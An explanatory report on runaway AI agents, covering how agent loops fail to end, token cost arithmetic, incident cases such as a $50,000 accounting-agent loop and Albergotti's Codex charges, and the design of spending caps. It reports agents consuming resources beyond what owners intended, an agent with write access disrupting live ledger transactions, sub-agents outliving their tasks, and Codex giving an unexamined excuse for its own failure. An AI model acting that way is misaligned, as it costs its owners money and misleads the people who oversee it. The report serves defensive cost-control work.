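# Stopping runaway AI agents: spend caps, loop detection, and escalation from pause to stop

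## How an AI agent comes to run on without end

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The tool may be a command line, a file editor, a web search or a connection to a company's database. People use agents to repair software, research questions or monitor servers, often without watching them work. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, including all its model calls, tool calls and any further agents (sub-agents) it starts. A run should end when the task does, but sometimes the agent keeps calling the model at its owner's expense until something else stops it.

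### The loop and its exits

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the similar software inside Claude Code, a competing product. In both, the program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's task, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final answer in text or a request for a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. The program, rather than the model, runs the requested tool, adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic counts each such round trip as one turn. Bolin uses the same word for everything between a user's message and the final answer, but the narrower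 sense is more useful for counting costs.

In a short example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the file and the tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all of them pass. In its fourth output, the agent announces the fix and requests no tool, so the loop ends.

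The loop normally ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool. It does not separately check that the task is complete, and the final message need not report success. Bolin notes that it may be a question to the user. If the edit had failed, the model would presumably have made another request, and the program would have carried it out too.

A run can also end when it reaches a limit the developer has set on turns, money or time. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on turns or spending by default. According to its documentation, this is fine for well-scoped tasks, but an open-ended prompt such as "improve this codebase" can run long. Some errors also end a run, such as a failed connection to the model provider. A failed command usually doesn't, because its error message becomes the next thing the model reads, as the three failing tests did. Even when permission rules block a tool,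 the model receives the refusal as a result, and Claude typically tries another approach. A timeout may not cover the whole run either. The one in Codex's command-line tool applies to a single command, not to the loop around it.

### What a long run costs

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters in English. Since the program resends the history on every turn, a long run pays for its early turns many times over. Suppose that each turn adds *a* tokens. The first call reads *a* tokens, the second 2*a*, and the *n*th *na*, so that *n* turns read

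*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens. Ten times as many turns cost nearly a hundred times as much. With *a* = 2,000, ten turns read 110,000 tokens and 100 turns read 10.1 million. Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of October 2026, lists $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's model for long-running coding and office work. At that price ten turns cost $0.44 and 100 turns cost $40.40.

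Two thousand tokens a turn is less than one average web page. Anthropic estimates that such a page takes about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation about 25,000. An agent that reads one large documentation page per turn has spent $82 after 40 turns.

The formula ignores output and caching. Output costs $20 per million tokens on the same model, but the provider bills each token as output only once, so 500 tokens of output per turn add just $1 over 100 turns. Caching makes a much bigger difference. The provider charges $5 per million tokens to store the part of the prompt it has already processed, then a reduced rate of $0.20 per million each time it reads that part back. If every turn stores its own 2,000 new tokens and reads all the earlier ones from the cache, the totals are as follows.

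| Turns | Input tokens | Without caching | With full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.44 | $0.12 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $40.40 | $2.98 |
| 500 | 250.5 million | $1,002.00 | $54.90 |

Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear rather than quadratic. That is true of the computation, but the customer's bill at Anthropic's rates still has a quadratic term, at a twentieth of the price. A cache hit requires the new prompt to begin with exactly the old one, so changing the tools or model mid-run can prevent one. The standard cache lasts only five minutes. If an agent with 200,000 tokens of history checks something every ten minutes, storing that history again costs about $1 per check, unless the developer has chosen the more expensive one-hour cache.

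The table stops at 500 turns because 500 turns of 2,000 tokens fill the one-million-token context window of recent Claude models, which is the most they can take in during one call. A run can continue past that point because both Codex and Claude Code compact the history as it nears the limit. They replace the older part with a summary, which makes the prompt short again. This allows long runs to continue whether or not the work is useful. Anthropic also warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive the summary, and these could include an instruction about when to give up.

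### How the loop fails to end

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. They did not watch agents at work, so their counts don't measure how often an agent gets stuck in such a loop.

Endless retries were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68. In a project named LiteRAG, the code calls the model for a plan and repeats the call until it gets one it can read and accept, with no cap on attempts. An assistant from NVIDIA has a worse variant. When the model's output is empty, the code adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls again, so each failure lengthens the next prompt. Retries are also the largest group of causes that *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) drew from public bug reports.

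Two agents can also keep each other running. For example, one agent writes a draft and the other reviews it, and each review calls for a new draft, which then needs another review. Each agent may behave sensibly on its own, but no rule ends the conversation. Hou and colleagues found 14 group conversations without a turn limit, across 13 projects.

A research loop is harder to spot. The agent keeps searching and reading, often with new queries, without learning anything that advances the task. Some code makes this more likely. In bisheng, another of the projects that Hou and colleagues examined, the program calls the model again for as long as the model's output contains a request for a web search, and each round adds to the history. The loop ends only when the output contains no such request. Hou and colleagues count 16 cases of unlimited tool calls of this general kind. They exclude agents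 that make no progress even though their code is sound, because this cannot be detected from the code, so the number of research loops in actual use remains unknown.

An agent can also run on by starting sub-agents that start more of their own. If every agent starts three, there are 243 agents at the fifth level below the first, and 364 in all. In Anthropic's design, a sub-agent begins with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response. This keeps the parent's history short, but it also means that history shows little of what the sub-agents consumed. Hou and colleagues found only five faults in a mixed group that includes delegation, so the pattern looks rarer than retries, at least in public code, though it can multiply costs much faster.

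### Runaway, or only long

A runaway agent is one that keeps consuming resources after it has stopped making progress on its task. A long or expensive run isn't necessarily a runaway, since a single request may legitimately take hundreds of tool calls. Suppose two agents have each used 100 turns and $40. One has reduced the number of failing tests from 60 to 3, while the other has been changing the same line back and forth since turn 20. Only the second is a runaway. Repetition is also a poor guide, because an agent that checks every minute whether a long computation has finished is doing its job, while an agent stuck in a research loop may never issue the same query twice.

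Hou and colleagues looked for a slightly different fault, which is code that lets a loop run without a limit. Such a loop is faulty even if it has ended after four turns every day for a year. Conversely, an agent with a limit of 30 turns can waste 25 of them, which makes it a runaway for a while even though its code is sound. A programmer can find a missing limit before the agent starts, but lack of progress shows only during the run, and a person or a program has to judge it.

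In a case study in *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of software agents, one runaway agent used about $15 in tokens before anyone detected it. At the uncached price above, a run that adds 2,000 tokens per turn would cost that much after 61 turns. The paper estimates by extrapolation that ten or more agents running in parallel would cost more than $100 an hour.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that operating systems lack the concepts needed to detect a runaway agent. They manage processes, which are running programs, and can limit a process's memory or processor time, but they don't represent its goal or the value of letting it continue. An ordinary program stuck in a loop also looks busy, but an agent's next step is not written in advance, and each step may buy something from an outside company. In Foster's hypothetical example, an agent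 that monitors a cloud system reacts to an anomaly by renting more machines and running diagnostic tools, and the cost becomes visible only after it has exceeded the budget.

### Zombies and orphans

People often use "zombie" for an agent, or a process an agent started, that is still running after they thought it had ended. In Unix, where the term comes from, it means nearly the opposite: a process that has finished but still has an entry in the system's process table. The entry holds the process's exit status, a number that indicates whether it succeeded, and remains until the parent, the process that started it, collects that status. A zombie executes nothing and uses almost no resources, so it cannot call a model or spend money, although a badly written parent can leave enough zombies to fill the table.

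An orphaned process is a child process that is still running after its parent has ended. On Unix-like systems, the operating system gives it a new parent and lets it continue. Suppose an agent starts a script that queries a paid service every few seconds, and then the agent's program crashes. The script may well keep running and adding charges. Most complaints about zombies are about orphaned processes like this one.

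Even "orphan" is too narrow a term for agents. A server from one task may keep running while its parent, the agent's program, is still open and busy with the next task. A scheduled job may have no process between the times it runs. The wider term is "leftover process", meaning a program, scheduled job or sub-agent that an agent started and that keeps running after the agent's task has ended. An agent can finish a task normally, with a correct answer, and still leave one behind. Foster points out that sub-agents may outlive their parent with goals and accumulated knowledge of their own, so ending them can destroy something of value. He finds no principled rule in current systems for when to end them.

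Engineers have proposed capping what a run may spend, which Khan observes limits the loss whatever the cause. They have also proposed having separate code watch the run for signs of a loop, or proving before it starts that every loop must end. An operator can also pause a doubtful run, stop it if nobody vouches for it, and cut the power if that fails. Some would leave the agent to limit itself. These approaches differ on what should end a run when neither the agent nor a person does. A limit set in advance will sometimes cut off good work, but judging progress during the run sometimes leads to mistakes too.

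## What the recorded incidents show

Most public evidence about runaway agents comes from people who had to pay for one. Some post bug reports, a few talk to the press, and security firms sometimes describe what happened to a client. These records can show that a failure happens and what it cost, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because hardly anyone reports an agent that finished on time.

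### A catalogue of overruns

Khan compiled the broadest record of incidents from GitHub issues, the public threads where developers discuss faults in code. Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, in January 2026, and kept the 21 that offered a setting for cost or tokens or had an issue about runaway spending. Khan then searched their issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", recorded 167 candidates, and catalogued 110 of them.

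An issue qualified if it mentioned a loss in dollars or a multiplied token count, described a specific fault, or had a maintainer (a developer in charge of the project) acknowledge the wider problem, so an entry need not involve any loss. Khan counts 63 of the 110 entries as confirmed overruns, in which a user reported reproducible symptoms of excessive cost. Another 28 are admissions by maintainers that a budget control is missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline.

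A second rater then labelled the issues without seeing the original labels, and the two sets agreed on 89.4% of 113 ratings. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Given how common each label was, chance alone would produce agreement of about 35%, so

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.837.

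The raters' agreement score of 0.837 is high, but they were choosing between four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request and statement by a maintainer. Khan concedes that the split into 63 overruns and 47 other entries is a separate editorial grouping, so the score does not directly support the count of overruns. The raters also had most trouble telling unfixed bugs from feature requests, and Khan warns that the count depends partly on how one separates the two.

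The raters agreed less about causes. Khan sorted the 110 entries into eight mechanisms. The largest are retry loops, with 27 entries, and poor cost visibility, with 22. Growing context and growing storage have 13 each, missing budget controls 12, delegation to sub-agents 11, and ignored settings and costly images or other media 6 each. When a second rater assigned the mechanisms independently, kappa was only 0.44 overall. It was 0.78 for cost visibility, so that count is more reliable than the one for retry loops. Hou and colleagues also found retries to be the most common pattern when they read the code of other projects, which gives the ranking some support.

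Many of these entries don't describe runaway agents. In one, a component meant to observe an agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. In another, the growing cost was partly deliberate. A maintainer of the agent toolkit smolagents explained that the team had decided not to shorten the record of earlier steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors".

Two entries about Claude Code come closer, because in both, compaction fell into a loop. In one, a user spent $235 in four days. The log in the other refers to at least ten more issues with the same symptoms, all from August to December 2025. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, from a single user, and Khan cautions that it dominates the total.

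Khan claims only that overruns recur across independently developed projects and doesn't estimate how often they happen. Projects entered the sample partly because someone had already complained about costs, and nobody knows how many runs their users started, so the 63 overruns can't be converted into a rate. The number of entries rose from 25 for 2024 to 52 for 2025, but people were also using agents more, so Khan doesn't treat the rise as a trend.

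To check whether the choice of projects had created the pattern, Khan selected 20 others by star ranking alone, collected 3,461 issues and read 186 of them. Sixty-three issues (the same number by coincidence) in 12 of the 20 projects appeared to qualify, and the main mechanisms recurred. This makes it less likely that the original 21 projects were unusual, although only one person coded the second sample, often from an issue's title and first comment. The 12 in 20 figure is the share of projects with at least one apparent case, so it is weak evidence about the risk in any given run.

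Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. Repairs could start only after somebody had complained, but they were often quick. Developers fixed one of the Claude Code faults in two days and a fault in CrewAI, another agent framework, the same day. The catalogue is likely to miss overruns that a limit prevented, because users would have little reason to open an issue about them. Khan's experiments with spending caps are therefore a better test of prevention.

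### An accounting agent and two credit cards

In the fastest loss, an accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another program's service) in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which is based on its own field observations. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises it.

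Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to the Mandiant report. An unnamed global financial-services company had the agent reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a field that should have been empty), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record.

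The figures imply about $3.33 per call and more than four calls per second. At the price of $4 per million input tokens used earlier, $3.33 buys about 830,000 tokens, most of the context window of a recent Claude model. One agent that waits for each reply before its next step would be unlikely to make four such calls a second. Either many calls ran in parallel or much of the money went to paid services other than the model. Help Net Security gives no breakdown, so the case is poor evidence of what an ordinary single loop can spend in an hour.

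Churchill also points out that the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and blames this access for the disrupted transactions. If he is right, a spending limit would have dealt with only part of the problem, because an agent can damage a live ledger with its first bad entry, when it has spent almost nothing.

Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller loss of his own in *AI makes mistakes, too*. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, used OpenAI's Codex on a home computer that he could reach remotely. After a glitch erased his chats, he asked Codex to revive a project, and the agent began reviewing the same data over and over. He was in Europe for two weeks with a poor connection and didn't check on it. When he got back, he found that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500, or about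 100 charges.

He had never set a limit on how often Codex could top up its credit. Codex's later explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", although Codex had written that prompt. This explanation deserves little weight, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a failure without examining its cause. The charges are better evidence. OpenAI gave him no refund.

The third case is milder still. In *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio and builds his own agents. Jenkins had a prepaid balance that refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. At dinner one weekend, he looked at his usage dashboard and saw that his coding session had cost $1,000. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had exempted himself.

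Jenkins blames much of the waste on the agent's mistakes, but he also blames his own choice of models and his habit of encouraging the agent until it had built something he didn't want. He was therefore approving the work as it went along for at least part of the weekend, which makes this a doubtful example of a runaway agent. A limit on repeated actions might not have caught it. Jenkins thinks the benefits of agents outweigh the occasional bill of this size.

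### The $47,000 conversation

The best-known story of runaway agents is also the hardest to verify. A team was using four agents built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and they reportedly continued for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill.

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies the original writer as Teja Kusireddy, an engineer. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarises the same events as a case study from a company called GetOnStack. The many retellings therefore seem to come from one team's account of its own failure, so their number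 doesn't make that account more reliable.

The accounts also disagree about how the team found out. Anhaia says the team learned of the problem from the monthly invoice, while Rapidflow Automation says the team discovered the bill on a dashboard. Data Party THU, in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, reposted a first-person version in which the team "watched the bill climb" from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. That is hard to reconcile with nobody noticing anything for eleven days.

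Hall writes in *How to stop an AI agent from burning $47,000 in a loop* that the system passed every health check throughout. This part is plausible because a health check usually tests whether a program is running and responding, and two agents that keep answering each other are doing both.

The weekly costs ZenML lists ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658. Even if the loop caused all of that spending, more than $21,000 of the reported $47,000 is unexplained. Late charges or bills for other services might make up the difference, but ZenML doesn't mention any.

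GetOnStack also had a commercial reason to tell the story. It spent six weeks writing about 3,500 lines of code for safeguards and other infrastructure, then began building a platform to let other teams set up the same protections with one command. ZenML takes the account seriously but warns that it is promotional. It adds that the team seems to have lacked basic monitoring and that existing tools could have prevented many of the problems.

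The story may still be true. Hou and colleagues found real code that would allow such a loop. But the figures of eleven days and $47,000 appear to come only from the team, and no retelling independently confirms them.

### Speed, discovery and the missing limit

In each case, the loss is roughly the spending rate multiplied by the time until somebody stopped the agent. The rates differ far more than the losses do. The table shows how long each agent would take to spend $500 at its average rate, or in Albergotti's case at the rate of his worst days.

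| Case | Reported loss | Period | Time to spend $500 | Who noticed | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | About 36 seconds | Not reported | Spending cap, according to Churchill |
| Two agents in conversation | $47,000, disputed | 11 days | About 3 hours | The team, from an invoice or dashboard | Turn limit and spending cap |
| Jenkins's coding session | $1,000 | A weekend | About a day | Jenkins, from his dashboard | Limit on refills |
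| Albergotti's Codex agent | Just under $500 | Up to two weeks | About 5 days | Albergotti, from the charges | Limit on top-ups |

The largest loss is about 100 times the smallest, but the fastest agent spent money about 12,000 times as quickly as the slowest. Speed matters for any plan that relies on a person to stop the agent. If Albergotti had checked his account once a day, he would probably have lost little more than $100. Daily checks would have been useless against the accounting agent, which did all its spending within an hour. Even if an alert had led someone to stop it within five minutes, it would have spent about $4,000.

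Albergotti and Jenkins both found the spending by looking at charges that had already gone through. Jenkins at least checked regularly and caught it the same weekend. In the two-agent case, the information was apparently available too, whichever version is true, but nobody acted on it in time. Poor cost visibility is the second-largest mechanism in Khan's catalogue, but better visibility would have helped these people only if they had looked sooner.

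Both personal accounts started with a prepaid balance, which stops an agent when the money runs out, provided the service refuses further calls. Automatic refills removed that protection. Albergotti's refills came in steps of $5 and Jenkins's in steps of $1,000, but the size made little difference because neither man had capped the number of refills.

These incidents do not establish that each missing limit should have been there, because the reports do not show how often a limit that would have stopped these four agents would also have interrupted useful work. A suitable limit is easy to choose in hindsight, when everyone knows the work was worthless. An operator who sets one in advance also has to allow for long runs that succeed. Incident reports contain almost no information about those runs, since a firm whose agent legitimately spent $2,000 on a difficult job has no reason to publish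 the fact.

The same selection affects how serious the problem looks overall. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 68% of American companies said some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, but a project can exceed its budget because people use it a lot. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a count by the data-security company Cyera, lists 137 incidents in which agents did real damage. Its text puts 19 of them under financial harm, while its chart shows 10, and the category includes trading agents that lost capital as well as runaway bills. On either figure, reports of deleted data and code are several times as common.

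Reports of limits that interfered with legitimate work are rarer. One entry in Khan's catalogue concerns an official example for Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, that shows developers how to make several agents work together. The example fails because of its own default token limit.

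## Capping what an agent may spend

With a hard cap, software outside the model adds up a run's cost and refuses the next call once the total reaches the limit, whatever the agent outputs. The operator doesn't have to judge whether the agent is making progress. A soft limit is only a warning to someone or an instruction to the agent, so the run can continue past it.

The main argument for a hard cap is that it limits the loss whatever caused the loop. An agent repeating a failed command, two agents that keep answering each other, and an agent stuck in a research loop all spend money through model calls, so a $10 cap stops each case at about $10. The cap works even if the developer didn't foresee the fault and nobody is watching.

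A cap doesn't measure progress, though, so a $10 cap allows an agent to waste $10 on a task worth 20 cents, and it can end a good run one call before the answer. It also covers only the spending connected to it. A cap on model calls, for example, doesn't count what an agent spends on renting servers or querying a paid database.

### Reserving money before the call

Nobody knows the exact cost of a model call in advance, because the length of the output is unknown until the model has finished. The request and the price list do give an upper limit, however. A program can set that amount aside before it sends the call, which is called a reservation, and correct the balance afterwards. It works in four steps:

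1. The program multiplies the number of input tokens, or a safe overestimate, by the input price.
2. It multiplies the longest output it will allow by the output price, and adds the two amounts.
3. It compares the sum with the remaining balance. If the sum is larger, it refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the sum at once and sends the call with that output limit.
4. When the reply arrives, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the difference to the balance.

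Suppose that a run has a cap of $10 and has already spent $9.20, which leaves $0.80. The next call has 60,000 input tokens and may produce up to 32,000 output tokens. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, the reservation is

60,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 32,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.24 + $0.64 = $0.88.

This is more than $0.80, so the program refuses the call and the run's total stays at $9.20. The program could instead lower the output limit to 28,000 tokens, which reduces the reservation to exactly $0.80. If the model then wrote only 3,000 tokens, the call would cost $0.30 and the program would return $0.50 to the balance.

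Caching complicates the first step. Storing text in the cache costs more than ordinary input, so a cautious program would reserve $0.94 for the original call.

The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Let *B* be the cap, *S* the cost of all finished calls, *R* the total of the reservations for calls still in progress, and *r* the reservation for a new call. The program admits the new call only if

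*S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*.

When the call ends, the program removes the call's reservation *r* from the total reserved, *R*, and adds the actual cost *c* to the total spent, *S*. If *c* ≤ *r*, the sum *S* + *R* does not rise, so spending stays within the budget *B*. The cap is guaranteed only if no estimate is too low and no other call can change the balance between the budget check and the reservation.

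Khan built a library that makes such reservations. For some providers, it counts every byte of the request as a token. This is safe because a token takes up at least one byte, but it reserves more than necessary because most tokens are longer. For Anthropic's models, the library doubles the estimate because the provider may add text to a request after the program sends it, such as longer tool descriptions. In the worst case Khan observed, the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88.

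### How a cap leaks

Many programs check the total only after a call has finished. In the example, the run has spent $9.20 of its $10, so a late check would allow the next call, and the total could reach $10.08. The excess is small here but grows with the length of the run. When the history nearly fills a one-million-token context window, the input for one more call costs about $4 without caching. If the run is then a cent below its cap, almost all of that $4 exceeds the cap.

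Docker Agent, a program for building and running agents, lets a developer limit the money, tokens or working time of a session, but it checks those limits only between turns, according to Docker's *Budget*. A session can therefore exceed its limit by whatever the current turn uses, and Docker advises developers to leave some headroom. In its sample message, a run has used $0.0312 against a limit of $0.0300. Like Anthropic's toolkit, Docker Agent sets no budget by default.

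Parallel agents can break a cap even if each one checks the balance before it spends. If the run with $0.80 left starts four sub-agents at the same moment, each can read the balance as $0.80 and make calls worth that much. Together they spend $3.20, which takes the total to $12.40. To prevent this, the program must keep one balance for the whole run and make the check and the deduction a single step, so that the second sub-agent sees only what remains after the first one's deduction. Docker at least keeps a shared balance for agents that use the same named budget, because otherwise a run could multiply its allowance by starting more sub-agents.

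Microsoft made the mistake of counting spending separately in each process in TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling the cost of agents. Its test ran a research agent and a summarising agent in separate processes, with a cap of $2 for the whole run. Each count started from zero, so the two agents could spend $4 between them, yet the system still passed every test. Microsoft then moved the count into a ledger that both agents share. By default, TokenOps still reads a local copy of the total before each call and updates the shared ledger just afterwards, because reading the ledger first would add a trip over the network. Agents that call at the same moment can presumably still overspend a little. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call.

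A cap can also rely on old data. If it uses billing records that arrive late, the agent keeps spending after it has passed the limit, and

excess ≈ spending rate × delay.

At the accounting agent's rate of $50,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay lets through about $8,300 in spending. At the roughly $100 a day of Albergotti's worst days, it lets through 70 cents. A ten-minute delay is therefore harmless for most single agents but expensive for agents that nobody can stop by hand.

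### Khan's experiments

Khan tested six ways of limiting an agent's spending, using a retry loop from one of the catalogued incidents. Each method had 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and a $0.02 cap. The agent exceeded the cap in every run with the five existing methods, but never with Khan's library, which can block a call before sending it.

That result is less decisive than it looks. Three of the five methods, the step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't count money at all. Khan included them because developers use them as spending limits, which the experiment shows is a mistake. The other two, a budget check added to LangGraph and a spending limit in LiteLLM, a server that passes model calls on to providers, count money only after each call. Khan also ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. The 30 runs of each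 method were therefore nearly identical, and Khan treats them as closer to one observation than to 30. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at four temperatures, in which the library never exceeded the cap and never wrongly refused a call.

A related experiment compared the same methods on three models, with a cap of $0.0054 and ten runs for each combination. The table gives the average total spending as a percentage of the cap.

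| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| LangGraph with a check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, check after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library, refusal before the call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

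The worst result, 1,395%, means the runs cost almost 14 times the cap, or about $0.075. AutoGen's limit of four turns kept spending to a third of the cap with one model but allowed nine times the cap with another. A turn limit ends the loop, but the cost of each turn depends on the model, its price and how much it writes.

The checks after each call did much better, letting spending exceed the cap by 5% to 68%. Those percentages look large partly because the cap was small. The largest excess was about $0.0037, which would hardly matter on a $10 cap. As the previous calculation shows, one extra call costs far more when a run is long. Khan tested a LiteLLM release from the 1.78 series, and Microsoft now lists LiteLLM documentation on spend reservation, so current versions may no longer allow this overspending.

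The figure for Claude Haiku is 0% because the library refused its first call. The reservation for that call was larger than the whole cap, so the agent did no work. In separate runs without a cap, the same model finished by itself after three steps and spent an amount equal to 66% of the cap. The two sets of runs may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that a cautious estimate can block a task that would have stayed within the cap.

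A developer running a single agent can get the benefit of reservations without Khan's library. Khan reports that a four-line Python counter did just as well when it used the same estimate, with no overruns in 30 runs. Khan claims an advantage for the library only where several agents share a budget.

To test that claim, Khan gave three sub-agents a joint cap of $0.0006 and let them call Claude Haiku at the same time. Each call cost $0.00023. With an ordinary shared counter, all three agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded a cost. Together they spent $0.00069, 15% over the cap, in all 30 runs. Khan then added a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check and change the balance, and the overruns disappeared. A version with a lock written in the programming language Rust also had no overruns.

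Khan's library is also written in Rust, and it uses the language's ownership rules to prevent two agents from holding the same piece of budget. The compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) rejects code that breaks these rules before anyone can run it. This protects developers who forget the lock, but using the lock correctly gives the same result. Most agent frameworks use Python, whose compiler can't make this check.

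Khan wrote the faulty counter for the experiment, and it fails only when the three calls together cost more than the cap. When Khan raised the cap to $0.00069 or more, the same code stayed within it. The result of 30 out of 30 therefore shows that the fault occurs reliably under that condition. Ordinary testing may miss the fault because a test with a generous cap would pass.

### The price of a safe estimate

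The lock prevented overruns but left two of the three sub-agents idle. The program reserved $0.00031 for each call, so two reservations would have exceeded the $0.0006 cap, even though two calls would actually have cost only $0.00046.

Khan measured this effect over 5,190 calls. The default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. The program returns the money a call did not use. Until it does, no other agent can spend that money, and near the end of the budget there may be money left that no agent can use.

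In one of Khan's tests on Rig, a Rust framework for agents, an agent had 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05. The program enforcing the cap allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, leaving $0.0096 unspent. The average task had cost about $0.0018, so the remainder would have paid for five more. But the program reserved about a cent per task, 5.6 times the actual cost, and less than a cent was left.

Better estimates reduce the waste. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls brought the median down to 2.1 times the cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought it close to the exact amount, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Over 100 turns, that adds about one and a half to three minutes, which hardly matters for an overnight coding job but may be too long for a customer waiting for a reply.

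A lower output limit also shrinks the reservation, as in the example with 28,000 tokens, but the model may run out of room before it finishes its answer. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) tested seven models on 60 chip-design tasks with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Three of the models used up the limit and returned no readable code on as many as 22 tasks. When Bhadra repeated the test with a limit of 16,384 tokens, one model solved 43 tasks instead of 28 and rose from fifth place to first. The model versions and the program that read the answers may also have changed between the two tests, so the limit may not explain the whole improvement. A truncated answer still costs money and may be useless. If the agent then retries, a tight limit can prolong the loop it was meant to contain.

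Estimates can be too low for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Khan warns that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the ordinary output limit may not cover, and that this reasoning can run to 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. At $20 per million tokens, a visible answer of 2,000 tokens costs $0.04, but the hidden reasoning could add between $0.20 and $2. A program that reserves only for the visible answer can therefore exceed its cap in a single call. Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning and then adding that limit to the reservation. This restores the guarantee but requires even larger reservations, up to 40 times the actual cost in some of Khan's tests.

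The correction after the call can also fail, because it usually relies on the usage that the provider reports. Khan cites four issues in Pydantic AI about usage reporting, and the final report may never arrive if the user cancels an answer halfway. A program that never compares its own count with the bill would not detect the discrepancy. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of them exceeded the cap, by an average of 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded it, by an average of 138%. In that case, checking the true bill after every third call reduced the number to 593 and the average excess to 22.9%.

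### Where to put the cap

A developer can put a spending cap in the agent's code, in a gateway, in the account with the model provider, in the cloud billing system or in a payment wallet. Caps closer to the agent can limit a single run more precisely, while those closer to the bill are harder to bypass.

Code around the agent can track each sub-agent's spending separately and block a call before it costs anything. But it can't control a script that calls the provider directly, and it needs the price of each model. Docker adds nothing to the total for a model whose price it doesn't have, such as one on a company's own server. It shows a warning, but a dollar cap will never stop a run that uses only such models.

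A gateway is a server through which a company's programs send their model calls. It can apply one rule to every call if the programs have no other route to the provider. Microsoft says gateways usually count by key, user or team, but one agent's run may use several keys, and one key may serve hundreds of runs. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, the security company Forcepoint recommends budgets for keys, users and teams. Those budgets help a company see who spent the money, but they don't limit a single run unless it has its own key.

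Model providers can refuse every call on an account, including calls from code that the company has forgotten about, but they don't always do so. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes between an alert, which lets calls continue, and a hard limit, which makes them fail. A customer can set either one monthly for a project or a whole organisation, but must switch on enforcement for a hard limit. Even then, OpenAI warns that enforcement takes effect after a short delay and that spending can slightly exceed the limit.

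OpenAI's project limits have not always blocked requests. Willison (2024), a software developer, welcomed the limits when they were new because, according to the settings page, requests over the limit would be rejected. A user later reported in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the support team had confirmed the limits only triggered notifications, contrary to the documentation. A company that depends on a provider's cap should therefore test it occasionally with a very low limit.

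Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for an organisation or a workspace within it. When a customer has set a limit, requests over it fail until access resumes or the customer raises the limit. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly limit per workspace that works the same way.

When an account reaches its spending limit, OpenAI returns error code 429, which it also uses when a program sends too many requests in a short time. Many programs wait and try again when they receive this code. An agent's program may therefore keep retrying after its money has run out, and resume spending when the limit resets. OpenAI includes a more specific code in the error, which the program should check before it retries.

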